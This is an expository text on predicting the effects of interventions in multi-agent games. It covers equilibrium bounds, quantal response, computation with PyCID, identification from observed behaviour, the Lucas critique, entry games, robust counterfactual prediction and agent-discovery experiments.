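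### When the highest and lowest equilibria move together

In supermodular games, the designer can predict the direction of an effect without predicting which equilibrium will occur. Each player's actions in these games are ordered from low to high, and the gain from switching to a higher action doesn't shrink when other players choose higher actions. If actions have several parts, raising one part must not make it less attractive to raise another. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1990) shows that, under mild conditions, a supermodular game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, both in pure policies. If a change makes higher actions more attractive to every player, neither of these equilibria moves down.

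The two firms deciding whether to invest play a game of this kind. Suppose the economy is good with probability 1/4 and neither firm has any further information. Investing then pays −1/4 on average if the other firm invests and −5/4 if it doesn't. A subsidy s for investing adds s to both figures:

| Subsidy | Lowest equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Neither invests | Neither invests |
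| Between 1/4 and 5/4 | Neither invests | Both invest |
| Above 5/4 | Both invest | Both invest |

To find the highest equilibrium, the designer can start with both firms investing, let each choose its best reply, and repeat until nothing changes. Starting with neither investing gives the lowest equilibrium. Finding these two takes much less work than finding every equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts proved that many kinds of learning lead players to behaviour between them. A subsidy just above 1/4 makes investment possible, but only a subsidy above 5/4 guarantees it.

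The result covers only the highest and lowest equilibria. When the subsidy s is between 1/4 and 5/4, there is also an equilibrium in which each firm invests with probability 5/4 − s. This probability falls from 90% to 10% as the subsidy rises from 0.35 to 1.15, because a firm with a larger subsidy is indifferent at a lower probability that the other invests. Investment can also fall if agents move from the highest old equilibrium to the lowest new one, even when neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium has fallen.

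The tax on defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma works in the same way if we treat cooperation as the higher action. The hiring game is not supermodular, because a lazy worker gains more from a degree when the firm is more willing to hire graduates, but the firm gains less from hiring graduates when more lazy workers get degrees. Reversing the order of either player's actions still leaves these effects in opposite directions.

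### Agents who make mistakes

So far the agents have chosen exact best responses. A designer who doubts this can use a looser rationality relation, such as the one for agents who settle for a policy within ε of the best:

π_D ∈ r_D if and only if (highest achievable payoff) − (payoff from π_D) ≤ ε.

Because this relation admits more rules, it can make predictions less precise. In the public lottery, for example, the worker gets 17/4 = 4.25 if the firm best responds exactly. If the firm hires graduates with probability x and non-graduates with probability y, its average payoff is (x + y)/2 − 1/2, which is highest when it hires everyone. A firm whose payoff is within ε of this maximum may hire only a fraction 1 − ε of applicants, so the worker's payoff can be anywhere from 4.25 − 5ε to 4.25. With ε = 0.1, it can be as low as 3.75. The firm's mistakes lower the worker's payoff by five times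 as much as its own, so a prediction can be quite inaccurate even when the agent is nearly rational.

A quantal response is more specific. The agent can choose any action, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the corresponding equilibrium in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995). In the usual logit version,

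π_D(d | pa_D) = exp(λ E[U | d, pa_D]) / Σ exp(λ E[U | d′, pa_D]),

where the sum runs over the available actions d′, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, the agent chooses the worse one 12% of the time at λ = 2 and 0.7% of the time at λ = 5.

This relation yields exactly one rule for given values of the other mechanisms, though the game as a whole may still have several equilibria. The formula depends only on the payoffs an agent expects after each observation, not on how likely the observation is. The odds of each temperament therefore no longer directly affect the worker's rule, and the designer can drop the observation condition from the relevance test and use the payoff condition alone.

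We can now recalculate two earlier predictions of the worker's expected payoff:

| Precision | Public lottery | Secretly forced university |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 4.25 | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| λ = 5 | 4.22 | 3.47 or 3.50 |
| λ = 2 | 3.65 | 2.93 |

The prediction for the lottery falls as the firm makes more mistakes. The prediction for the secret policy becomes much more precise, because workers now sometimes get degrees by mistake even in the no-university equilibrium. Going to university reduces a lazy worker's payoff more than a hard worker's, so lazy workers make this mistake far less often. Almost every graduate is therefore hard-working, so the firm hires graduates and q is close to 1. That prediction requires the designer to believe this account of mistakes. If parents pushed mostly lazy children into university, the firm would learn to reject graduates, and q would be close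 to 0.

At λ = 5, the hiring game still has three equilibria, close to the no-university, mixed and all-university ones. At λ = 2, it has only one, in which nearly everyone goes to university. The firm now turns away enough non-graduates by mistake to give some hard workers a reason to go to university. The remaining non-graduates are then less likely to be hard workers, so the firm hires fewer of them, and more workers go to university.

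When the agents are language models, the designer has to find out how they choose before picking a rationality relation. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, had several models play two-player games repeatedly. GPT-4 did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma but badly in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing so. It tended to keep choosing its preferred option, even when its partner alternated between the two. It coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its scores are no guide to current models. But the experiment shows that a model's success in a game with a dominant action is weak evidence that it will do well in a game with several equilibria, where the players also have to settle on the same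 one.

### Computing the set

Hammond and colleagues provide PyCID, an open-source Python library for building and solving these games. The user lists the arrows, assigns the decision and utility variables to agents, and supplies the possible actions and probability tables. PyCID then finds all Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in pure policies. For two-agent games, it can also look for equilibria in random policies by converting the game to a payoff table and passing it to another library, Nashpy.

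The user still has to interpret the output carefully. The original hiring game has three equilibria in pure policies, but a list of them leaves out the mixed equilibrium and includes only the values 0 and 1 from the ranges of hiring probabilities.

No known method is fast on all games. Finding even an approximate equilibrium in random policies is PPAD-complete, so it belongs to a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method. Designers often face a harder problem because they need to know about all the equilibria. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a specified payoff. Even with the policies fixed, calculating probabilities in a large causal network is intractable in general.

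The number of possible policies also grows very quickly with how much agents observe. An agent that sees five yes-or-no facts can face 32 different situations, so with two actions it has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, pure decision rules.

Mishra and colleagues' algorithm needs a diagram with a small treewidth, as well as few agents and few actions. Treewidth measures how far a diagram is from being a tree, and so roughly how many variables a calculation has to handle together. A chain of variables has a treewidth of 1 however long it is, while a diagram in which every variable connects to every other has the largest possible treewidth.

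Subgames can also reduce the work. In a test by Hammond and colleagues, the agents each choose heads or tails. One agent wins if everyone chooses heads. The others form pairs, and in each pair one agent wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. The game tree has no smaller subgames, but the diagram shows that each pair is a separate game, so PyCID can solve the pairs one at a time and then find the first agent's best response. With nine agents, this was about a thousand times faster than solving the tree. However, Hammond and colleagues designed this game to have many separate parts. The hiring game has none, and they expect such games to take about as long to solve with the diagram as with the tree.

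Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, use a similar method for a single agent. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Savings are the only link between the periods, so Benthall and Lujan solve the second period for every level of savings, then use the result to solve the first. They leave equilibria among several agents to future work.

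Solving a game one subgame at a time finds only subgame-perfect equilibria, so it can miss other Nash equilibria, such as the one where the second robot always patrols. A designer who needs a guarantee that holds in every Nash equilibrium has to search the whole game or prove the guarantee another way.

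## Learning the effect from observed behaviour

Every prediction so far assumed that the designer already knew the game's payoffs and probabilities. A real designer usually has records of how people behaved under the old rules and has to use them to work out the effect of a change. Hammond et al. and Mishra et al. define the effects of interventions and compute them in fully specified games. Most results on learning these effects from data come from econometrics, where economists estimate games from records of auctions, school places and firms entering markets.

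An effect is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If they leave a range of values, the effect is partially identified. More records of the same kind reduce sampling error but don't shrink this range. The designer needs a new assumption or a new kind of data to shrink it.

### Changes the agents don't know about

A post-policy change leaves every decision rule as it was, so the designer needs to know what the rules are but not why the agents chose them. Suppose the government wants to predict the worker's payoff if it secretly sends everyone to university. The truncated factorisation gives

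E[U¹ | do(D¹ = g)] = Σ P(t) · P(d² | g) · U¹(t, g, d²),

where the sum runs over temperaments t and hiring decisions d². The designer can estimate P(t) from records of temperament and P(d² | g) from records of how the firm treated graduates. Nothing in the formula depends on the firm's payoffs, or on whether the firm is rational. The estimate is right under three conditions:

- The designer has the right graph.
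- There is no hidden common cause, meaning a variable missing from the records that influences two or more of the variables in them.
- Every relevant situation occurs in the records. Here, some graduates must have applied for jobs.

Hammond and colleagues assume that their structural causal games have no hidden common causes, and that each variable has its own independent source of randomness. But real data often have hidden common causes. Temperament, for example, influences both education and payoff, so a designer has to account for it. In the mixed equilibrium, graduates get an average payoff of 4. If the records omit temperament, the designer might expect a worker whom the government secretly sends to university to get 4 as well. Such workers would average 7/2, because only hard workers choose to go in this equilibrium, while half of the workers the government sends are lazy.

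The equilibrium itself can be a hidden common cause. Suppose the designer pools the records of two towns, one where nobody goes to university and one where everybody does. In the pooled records, firms hire every graduate and every non-graduate, so education appears to make no difference to anyone's chances of being hired. But all the graduates come from one town and all the non-graduates from the other. Pooling hides the fact that the records don't show how firms in either town would treat the kind of applicant they never meet.

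### Situations that never arise

If nobody in a town goes to university, P(d² | g) cannot be estimated from the town's records. The effect of secretly sending workers to university is therefore only partially identified, and their expected payoff can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. More records from the same town would not narrow this range, because none of them would include a graduate.

Assuming rationality sometimes narrows such a range. Suppose everybody in a town goes to university, and the government secretly keeps one worker from going. That worker's payoff is 5y, where y is the firm's chance of hiring a non-graduate, so without further assumptions it lies between 0 and 5. But lazy workers choose to get a degree, which lowers their payoff by 2 and guarantees them a job worth 5. This choice is rational only if 5y is at most 3, so the range shrinks to between 0 and 3. The argument assumes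 that workers are right about how the firm would treat non-graduates, although nobody has tested this.

We can't conclude anything by the same reasoning in the town where nobody gets a degree. Workers there already get 5 without a degree, so they wouldn't pursue one even if the firm hired every graduate.

The government could settle the question with a small trial. If it secretly sent 100 workers to university, the share that the firm hired would estimate q, the firm's chance of hiring a graduate, to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. This would give the worker's expected payoff, 5q − 3/2, to within about 0.5. The trial has to be small because a firm that met many graduates could learn that half of them were hard-working and change its hiring rule.

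For the same reason, the trial would not predict the effect of a public programme. If the firm rejected all 100 graduates, the designer would correctly conclude that secretly sending a worker to university gives an expected payoff of −3/2. But a firm that knew the government was sending everyone would hire them, and the worker would get 7/2. Adding more workers to the trial would only give a more precise estimate of the payoff under the secret intervention.

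### The Lucas critique

The trial's failure to predict the effect of a public programme is an example of the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the statistical models that governments were using to choose economic policy. Their equations described how households and firms had behaved under earlier policies.

In a mechanised graph, the critique concerns the arrows into decision rules. The parameters of chance and utility variables have no incoming arrows, so a designer who knows them can reuse them in the new game and work out the decision rules again. To do this, the designer must know the payoffs and make a rationality assumption, neither of which was needed for the secret change.

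*Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) describes the usual way of doing this, called structural estimation. The analyst assumes that the observed actions were in equilibrium, infers what preferences would have made them optimal, and then solves the new game for agents with those preferences. In a first-price auction, for example, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders offer less than the item is worth to them. If the auctioneer switches to a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bids may change. The auctioneer can predict the new bids by first inferring from the old ones what the item is worth to each bidder.

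Structural estimation answers the Lucas critique only if the payoffs themselves do not respond to the policy. The day-care fine may have changed how much guilt parents felt about being late. If so, even an accurate estimate of their old payoffs would have given a wrong prediction.

Records of the old game may also fail to determine the payoffs. In the running example, the firm loses 2 by hiring a lazy worker. Suppose the designer doesn't know this figure, and nobody in the town goes to university. Half of the applicants are hard-working, and the firm hires everyone. A firm that lost 3 would also hire everyone, since it would hire whenever the chance that an applicant is hard-working is above 3/7. The designer therefore can't tell from the records whether the loss is 2 or 3.

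Suppose the government publicly sends a group of workers to university, only 40% of whom are hard-working, and nobody else goes. If a firm loses 2 by hiring a worker who isn't hard-working, it gains 0.4 · 4 − 0.6 · 2 = 0.4 on average by hiring a graduate instead of rejecting them, so it hires the whole group. If it loses 3, it would get 0.4 · 4 − 0.6 · 3 = −0.2, so it rejects the group. The workers' average payoff is 3.4 if they are hired and −1.6 if they are rejected, and the town's records give no reason to expect one over the other.

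### Predicting without knowing the payoffs

Some public changes are predictable even though the payoffs are not identifiable. If the government publicly sends everyone to university, half of the graduates are hard-working. The firm already faces a pool of applicants of whom half are hard-working, and it hires them. Its payoff doesn't depend on education, so it will hire the graduates too, whether it loses 2 or 3 by hiring a lazy one. The designer can therefore predict the worker's payoff of 7/2 without knowing the size of that loss. The prediction requires only that the firm best responds, isn't exactly indifferent, and doesn't care about education for its own sake.

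The new situation differs from the old one in a way that doesn't matter to the firm, so the designer can read the firm's response from existing records. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (2020) develops a general version of this idea for policies that change the observed circumstances in which agents play. If the new circumstances already occur in the data, the distribution of outcomes under them is the same in the old and new games, provided that the way agents settle on an equilibrium doesn't change. For example, to predict how airlines would respond to a lower landing fee at one airport, an analyst could look at similar airports that already charge that fee. If the new circumstances don't occur in the data, the designer can only put bounds on the distribution of outcomes.

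The same data can identify one counterfactual and not another, as in an auction with a reserve price, below which the seller won't sell. Suppose two bidders' values for an item are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, each bidder does best to bid their true value. With a reserve of 0.5, a bidder whose value is below 0.5 gets nothing from any bid below the reserve, so we can't infer the bidder's value from these bids.

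If the seller raises the reserve to 0.6, the bidders with unknown values still stay out, so they don't affect the predicted revenue of about 0.405. If the seller removes the reserve, their values do affect revenue. They might all be close to 0 or all close to 0.5, so the expected revenue could be anything from 0.17 to 0.54. The old auction earned about 0.42, so the seller can't tell whether removing the reserve would raise or lower revenue. Peysakhovich and colleagues simulated a similar auction and found the same pattern, with very wide bounds for reserves below the original and narrower ones above it.

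### Two firms deciding whether to enter a market

When a game has several equilibria, it is harder to infer payoffs from behaviour, because the analyst doesn't know which equilibrium produced the data. Economists have studied this problem mostly in entry games, where each firm decides whether to operate in a market.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, use the following payoffs for such a game. A firm that stays out gets 0. A firm that enters pays an entry cost of either 0 or 2, and earns revenue of 3 if it is alone or 1 if its rival also enters. Suppose for now that the firms know each other's costs and don't randomise. A low-cost firm always enters. A high-cost firm gets 1 if it enters alone and −1 if its rival also enters, so it enters only if its rival stays out.

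| | Firm 2 has low costs | Firm 2 has high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 has low costs | Both enter | Only firm 1 enters |
| Firm 1 has high costs | Only firm 2 enters | Either firm 1 or firm 2 enters |

The bottom right cell has two equilibria. Let h₁ and h₂ be the firms' chances of having high costs, which we take to be independent, and let s be the share of markets in that cell where firm 1 is the one that enters. Then

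P(both enter) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂),

P(only firm 1 enters) = (1 − h₁)h₂ + s · h₁h₂.

Suppose an analyst observes many markets but not the firms' costs. Both firms enter in a quarter of the markets, only firm 1 enters in half, and only firm 2 enters in the remaining quarter. These shares give two independent equations for three unknowns, h₁, h₂ and s. Because s must lie between 0 and 1, h₁ must lie between 1/4 and 1/2. Each value of h₁ determines h₂, which falls from 2/3 to 1/2 as h₁ rises across that range.

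Now the government wants competition in more markets, and can subsidise one of the firms so that entering is always profitable for it. The other firm then enters exactly when its own costs are low.

| When both have high costs | h₁ | h₂ | Both enter if firm 1 gets the subsidy | Both enter if firm 2 gets the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 always enters | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Firm 1 always enters | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

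The two rows are the extremes, and everything in between is also possible. The government can't predict how many markets would have competition, but subsidising firm 2 is at least as good a choice as subsidising firm 1, whatever the value of s. Subsidising firm 2 gives at least half of the markets two firms, and subsidising firm 1 gives at most half.

Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model incomplete when it allows more than one outcome for the same circumstances, as this one does. An analyst can complete the model by assuming a value for s, for example that the two firms are equally likely to enter. Each unknown then has a single value. But *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) warns that such assumptions can misspecify the model if the analyst has no good reason for them.

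Another approach is to predict only what all the equilibria have in common. In this game, exactly one firm enters when both have high costs, so the number of entrants is the same in both equilibria. Early studies of entry relied on this. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, point out that the number of entrants can vary between equilibria when firms differ. For instance, a large firm may have the market to itself in one equilibrium, while two small firms share it in another.

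Ciliberto and Tamer therefore keep all the parameter values for which some selection rule fits the data, and they allow the rule to differ from one market to another. They applied the method to US airlines, treating each trip between two airports as a market, and found that competition from large airlines such as American and Delta affected rivals' profits differently from competition from low-cost carriers. They also used the estimates to predict that airlines would serve more markets from Dallas Love airport if the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted competition on routes from there, were repealed.

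The right kind of variation in the data can remove the ambiguity. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, use exclusion restrictions, variables that affect one firm's profit but not its rival's. Suppose that in some markets firm 1 already owns a terminal, which makes it practically certain to enter but does not affect firm 2's costs. Firm 2 then enters these markets exactly when its costs are low, so its entry rate there is 1 − h₂. This also gives the effect of subsidising firm 1, since the subsidy would make firm 1 practically certain to enter every market.

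### Models that are slightly wrong

Structural estimation relies on strong assumptions, and Peysakhovich and colleagues developed a method for checking how much a prediction depends on them. They list four:

- People played an equilibrium of the old game and will play an equilibrium of the new one.
- Only one distribution of preferences fits the observed actions.
- The new game has only one equilibrium.
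- The analyst has specified the payoffs correctly.

Their method, robust multi-agent counterfactual prediction (RMAC), relaxes these assumptions by a chosen amount ε. For each observed action, the analyst considers every pair of a possible preference and a possible new action for which

regret in the old game ≤ ε and regret in the new game ≤ ε,

where regret is how much more the person could have gained by acting differently. The analyst then finds the pairs that give the highest and lowest values of the quantity of interest, such as an auctioneer's revenue. With ε = 0, this amounts to assuming exact equilibrium, and the range reflects only the several preferences or equilibria that fit. A larger ε allows for people who make small mistakes, or for payoffs that differ slightly from those in the model.

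In their main auction experiment, they simulated 1,000 bids from a first-price auction with two bidders, whose values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then asked what a second-price auction would earn, which is 1/3 under the standard assumptions. The bounds on revenue were wide, and much wider than the statistical error, even though ε was only 0.01, about 3% of the winner's average gain. (They put it at 4%, but the average gain is 1/3, not the 1/4 they give.)

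This is because a small mistake costs the bidder very little. Someone who bids Δ below their best bid loses only about Δ²/2, because the lower bid changes the result only when the rival's bid falls in the narrow gap between the two bids. But if everyone bids Δ less, revenue falls by about Δ. With ε = 0.01, Δ can be as large as √0.02 ≈ 0.14. The pessimistic prediction includes a second fall of about the same size, because the analyst may also have overestimated how much bidders value the item.

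They also studied school choice, with three students and three schools, A, B and C. A student gets a payoff of 5 from their favourite school, 4 from their second choice and 0 from their third. The Boston mechanism gives as many students as possible their stated first choice, so a student may do better by ranking a less popular school first. Under random serial dictatorship, students pick schools in a random order, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences.

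Suppose all three students prefer A, then B, then C. In the symmetric equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, each student names B as their first choice with probability 1/3, to avoid competing for A. But honest students would submit the same reports if a third of them preferred B. Switching to random serial dictatorship makes students honest if they have been lying, but has no effect on honesty if they were honest already. Both cases produce the same records, so even a tiny ε gave wide bounds.

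In a third set of experiments, groups of 11 people chose a point on a line. Two of the mechanisms gave people no reason to lie, but the predictions for these two were not equally robust. When the group chooses the median report, someone with an extreme view can usually misreport without ending up worse off, because their report rarely changes the median. When people also pay for the effect of their report on everyone else, each misreport changes what they pay. Whether an analyst can trust the reports therefore depends on how much people would lose by lying, as well as on whether honesty is optimal.

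Computing RMAC's exact bounds is NP-hard, so Peysakhovich and colleagues use a learning procedure. If it converges, it finds a prediction that no change to a single data point's preference and action would make more extreme, but changing several data points at once might. The reported bounds can therefore be too narrow. They also depended heavily on the range of preferences the analyst allowed at the start. Finally, RMAC assumes that people's regret is small, which excludes people who make large systematic mistakes.

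### When the designer doesn't know what the agents know

In the entry game, we assumed that firms know each other's costs. Bergemann and colleagues drop assumptions of this kind. They assume instead that people have the same information, whatever it is, in the old and new games and use it rationally.

Their method imagines that people play both games at once, on the same information, and get the sum of the payoffs. For a single person, let a be the action in the old game, â the action in the new one, and θ the unknown state. The analyst looks for joint probabilities φ(a, â, θ) that match the data on a and θ and satisfy

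Σ φ(a, â, θ) [u(a, θ) − u(a′, θ)] ≥ 0,

Σ φ(a, â, θ) [û(â, θ) − û(â′, θ)] ≥ 0

for all a, â and all alternatives a′ and â′, where the sums run over θ, and u and û are the old and new payoffs. The inequalities say that the person wouldn't want to change either action, given what both actions reveal about their information. With several players, the solutions are the Bayes correlated equilibria of the combined game. The constraints are linear, so the analyst can find the highest and lowest possible payoffs by linear programming without ever working out what people know.

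In one of their examples, a worker can take a job or stay out and get 0. The job is worth 1 or −1 with equal probability. The analyst observes what the worker chose and what the job was worth, and wants to predict the worker's payoff if the government adds a subsidy of 1/2 for taking the job.

| How often the worker chose correctly, for both kinds of job | Expected payoff with the subsidy |
|---|---|
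| 50% of the time | 0.5 |
| 75% of the time | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 100% of the time | 0.75 |

A worker who is always right must know what the job is worth, so with the subsidy they will still take only good jobs. If the worker is right half the time, they can't know anything about the job's worth and will take every job once it is subsidised. In both cases, the worker's behaviour shows what they know, so the prediction is a single number.

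A worker who is right 75% of the time might have a hint that is always 75% reliable, or might know the answer half the time and guess the rest of the time. These two workers earn the same without the subsidy, but the second does better with it, because they can turn down a job when they know for certain that it is bad.

The range can widen if the analyst doesn't see what the job would have been worth to those who stayed out. If everyone who took the job found it good, the predicted payoff with the subsidy is now between 0.75 and 1, because those who stayed out may have known the job was bad, or may have had an even chance of a good one and no way to tell. The missing data make no difference for a tax on taking the job, because anyone who stayed out before will stay out again.

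Bergemann and colleagues' entry game shows that behaviour can also reveal what firms know about each other. In their data, all four combinations of costs are equally likely, and each firm enters exactly when its costs are low. A high-cost firm would gain 1 by entering against another high-cost firm, which stays out, and would lose 1 against a low-cost firm, which enters. It therefore stays out only if it thinks its rival has low costs with probability at least 1/2. Because the cost combinations are equally likely, this probability must average exactly 1/2 over everything the firm might learn. It can't be above 1/2 in some cases without being below 1/2 in others, so it must always be 1/2, and high-cost firms know nothing about their rivals' costs.

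Low-cost firms enter regardless of what they know, so we cannot use the data to infer what they know. This gap would matter for predicting the effect of an entry tax of 1.5, because with the tax a low-cost firm would make a profit only if it entered alone.

The method depends on the assumption that information stays the same, as *Data-Driven Persuasion* points out when contrasting it with a setting where the designer controls the information. The assumption is reasonable for a tax or a subsidy, but it can't hold when the intervention itself adds or cuts an information link, for example by hiding education from the firm.

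Without that assumption, the bounds can be too wide to use. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) studies a policy that affects entry by McDonald's and Burger King, and lets the firms' information and the choice of equilibrium change in any way after the policy. Under Bayes correlated equilibrium, the probability that Burger King would enter could take any value from 0 to 1. A stricter equilibrium concept gave much narrower bounds. But stronger assumptions about information can give qualitatively misleading predictions, as Grieco found with data on grocery stores.

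### Changing the system and letting it retrain

When the agents are software, the designer may be able to run the experiment directly. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To test whether a system is an agent, the experimenter changes a mechanism, lets the system learn again, and checks whether its decision rule has changed.

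The first example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 70% of the time, so a mouse that has learned this goes right. The experimenter can then change the probabilities so that the cheese is usually on the left. If the mouse goes left after enough further trials, its decision rule depends on where the cheese tends to be. The mechanised graph shows this dependence as an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

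How long the change lasts determines what the experiment measures. If the experimenter changes the cheese's location in every trial, the mouse can adapt, so the intervention is pre-policy. If the experimenter changes it only once, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse behaves as it did before, so the intervention is post-policy.

Kenton and colleagues give one algorithm that builds the mechanised graph from experiments like these, and another that uses the graph to identify which variables are decisions and which are the payoffs they serve. Under their assumptions, the designer can recover the game's diagram without knowing in advance who the agents are or what they want.

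An experiment that leaves an agent's rule unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it. If the experimenter reduces the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.6, the mouse still does best by going right, so its rule stays the same, although a larger reduction would have changed it. In a game with several agents, if the designer changes the firm's payoffs and lets everyone retrain, the worker's rule may change only because the firm's did. To test for a direct arrow, the designer has to hold the firm's rule fixed. If the game has several equilibria, the agents may also reach a different one each time they train, so the designer should compare many runs with the change to many without it.

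Whether something counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues treat a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, which stays fixed after training.

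This affects how a designer should classify an intervention. Suppose the firm in the running example uses automated hiring software. If the government announces that it is sending everyone to university but the firm doesn't update the software, it will treat graduates as before. The public programme then has the same effect as a secret one until the firm retrains or replaces the software.

### What each kind of intervention requires

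| Intervention | Data | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Secret change to a variable | Records of every situation that the change creates, including any common causes, or a small secret trial | The graph is right, and the agents don't find out |
| Secret change to payoffs | Records of outcomes under the old payoffs | The designer knows the new payoffs, and the agents don't find out |
| Public change to payoffs | Records of actions, with enough variation to infer the old payoffs, or records of agents who already face the new ones | Agents are rational to a stated degree, and either the designer knows how they select an equilibrium or accepts bounds |
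| Public change to one agent's policy | The other agents' payoffs, or records of how they behave in an equivalent situation | The other agents respond rationally and believe the announcement |
| Public change to information | Payoffs, and the probabilities of the facts that the agents will or won't see | As for payoffs, but the designer can't assume that agents' information stays the same |
| Change that only some agents know of | As for a public change for those who know, and as for a secret change for the rest | The designer also knows what each agent believes the others know |
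| Any change to software that the designer can retrain | Many training runs with and without the change | Training settles down, and the test resembles real use |
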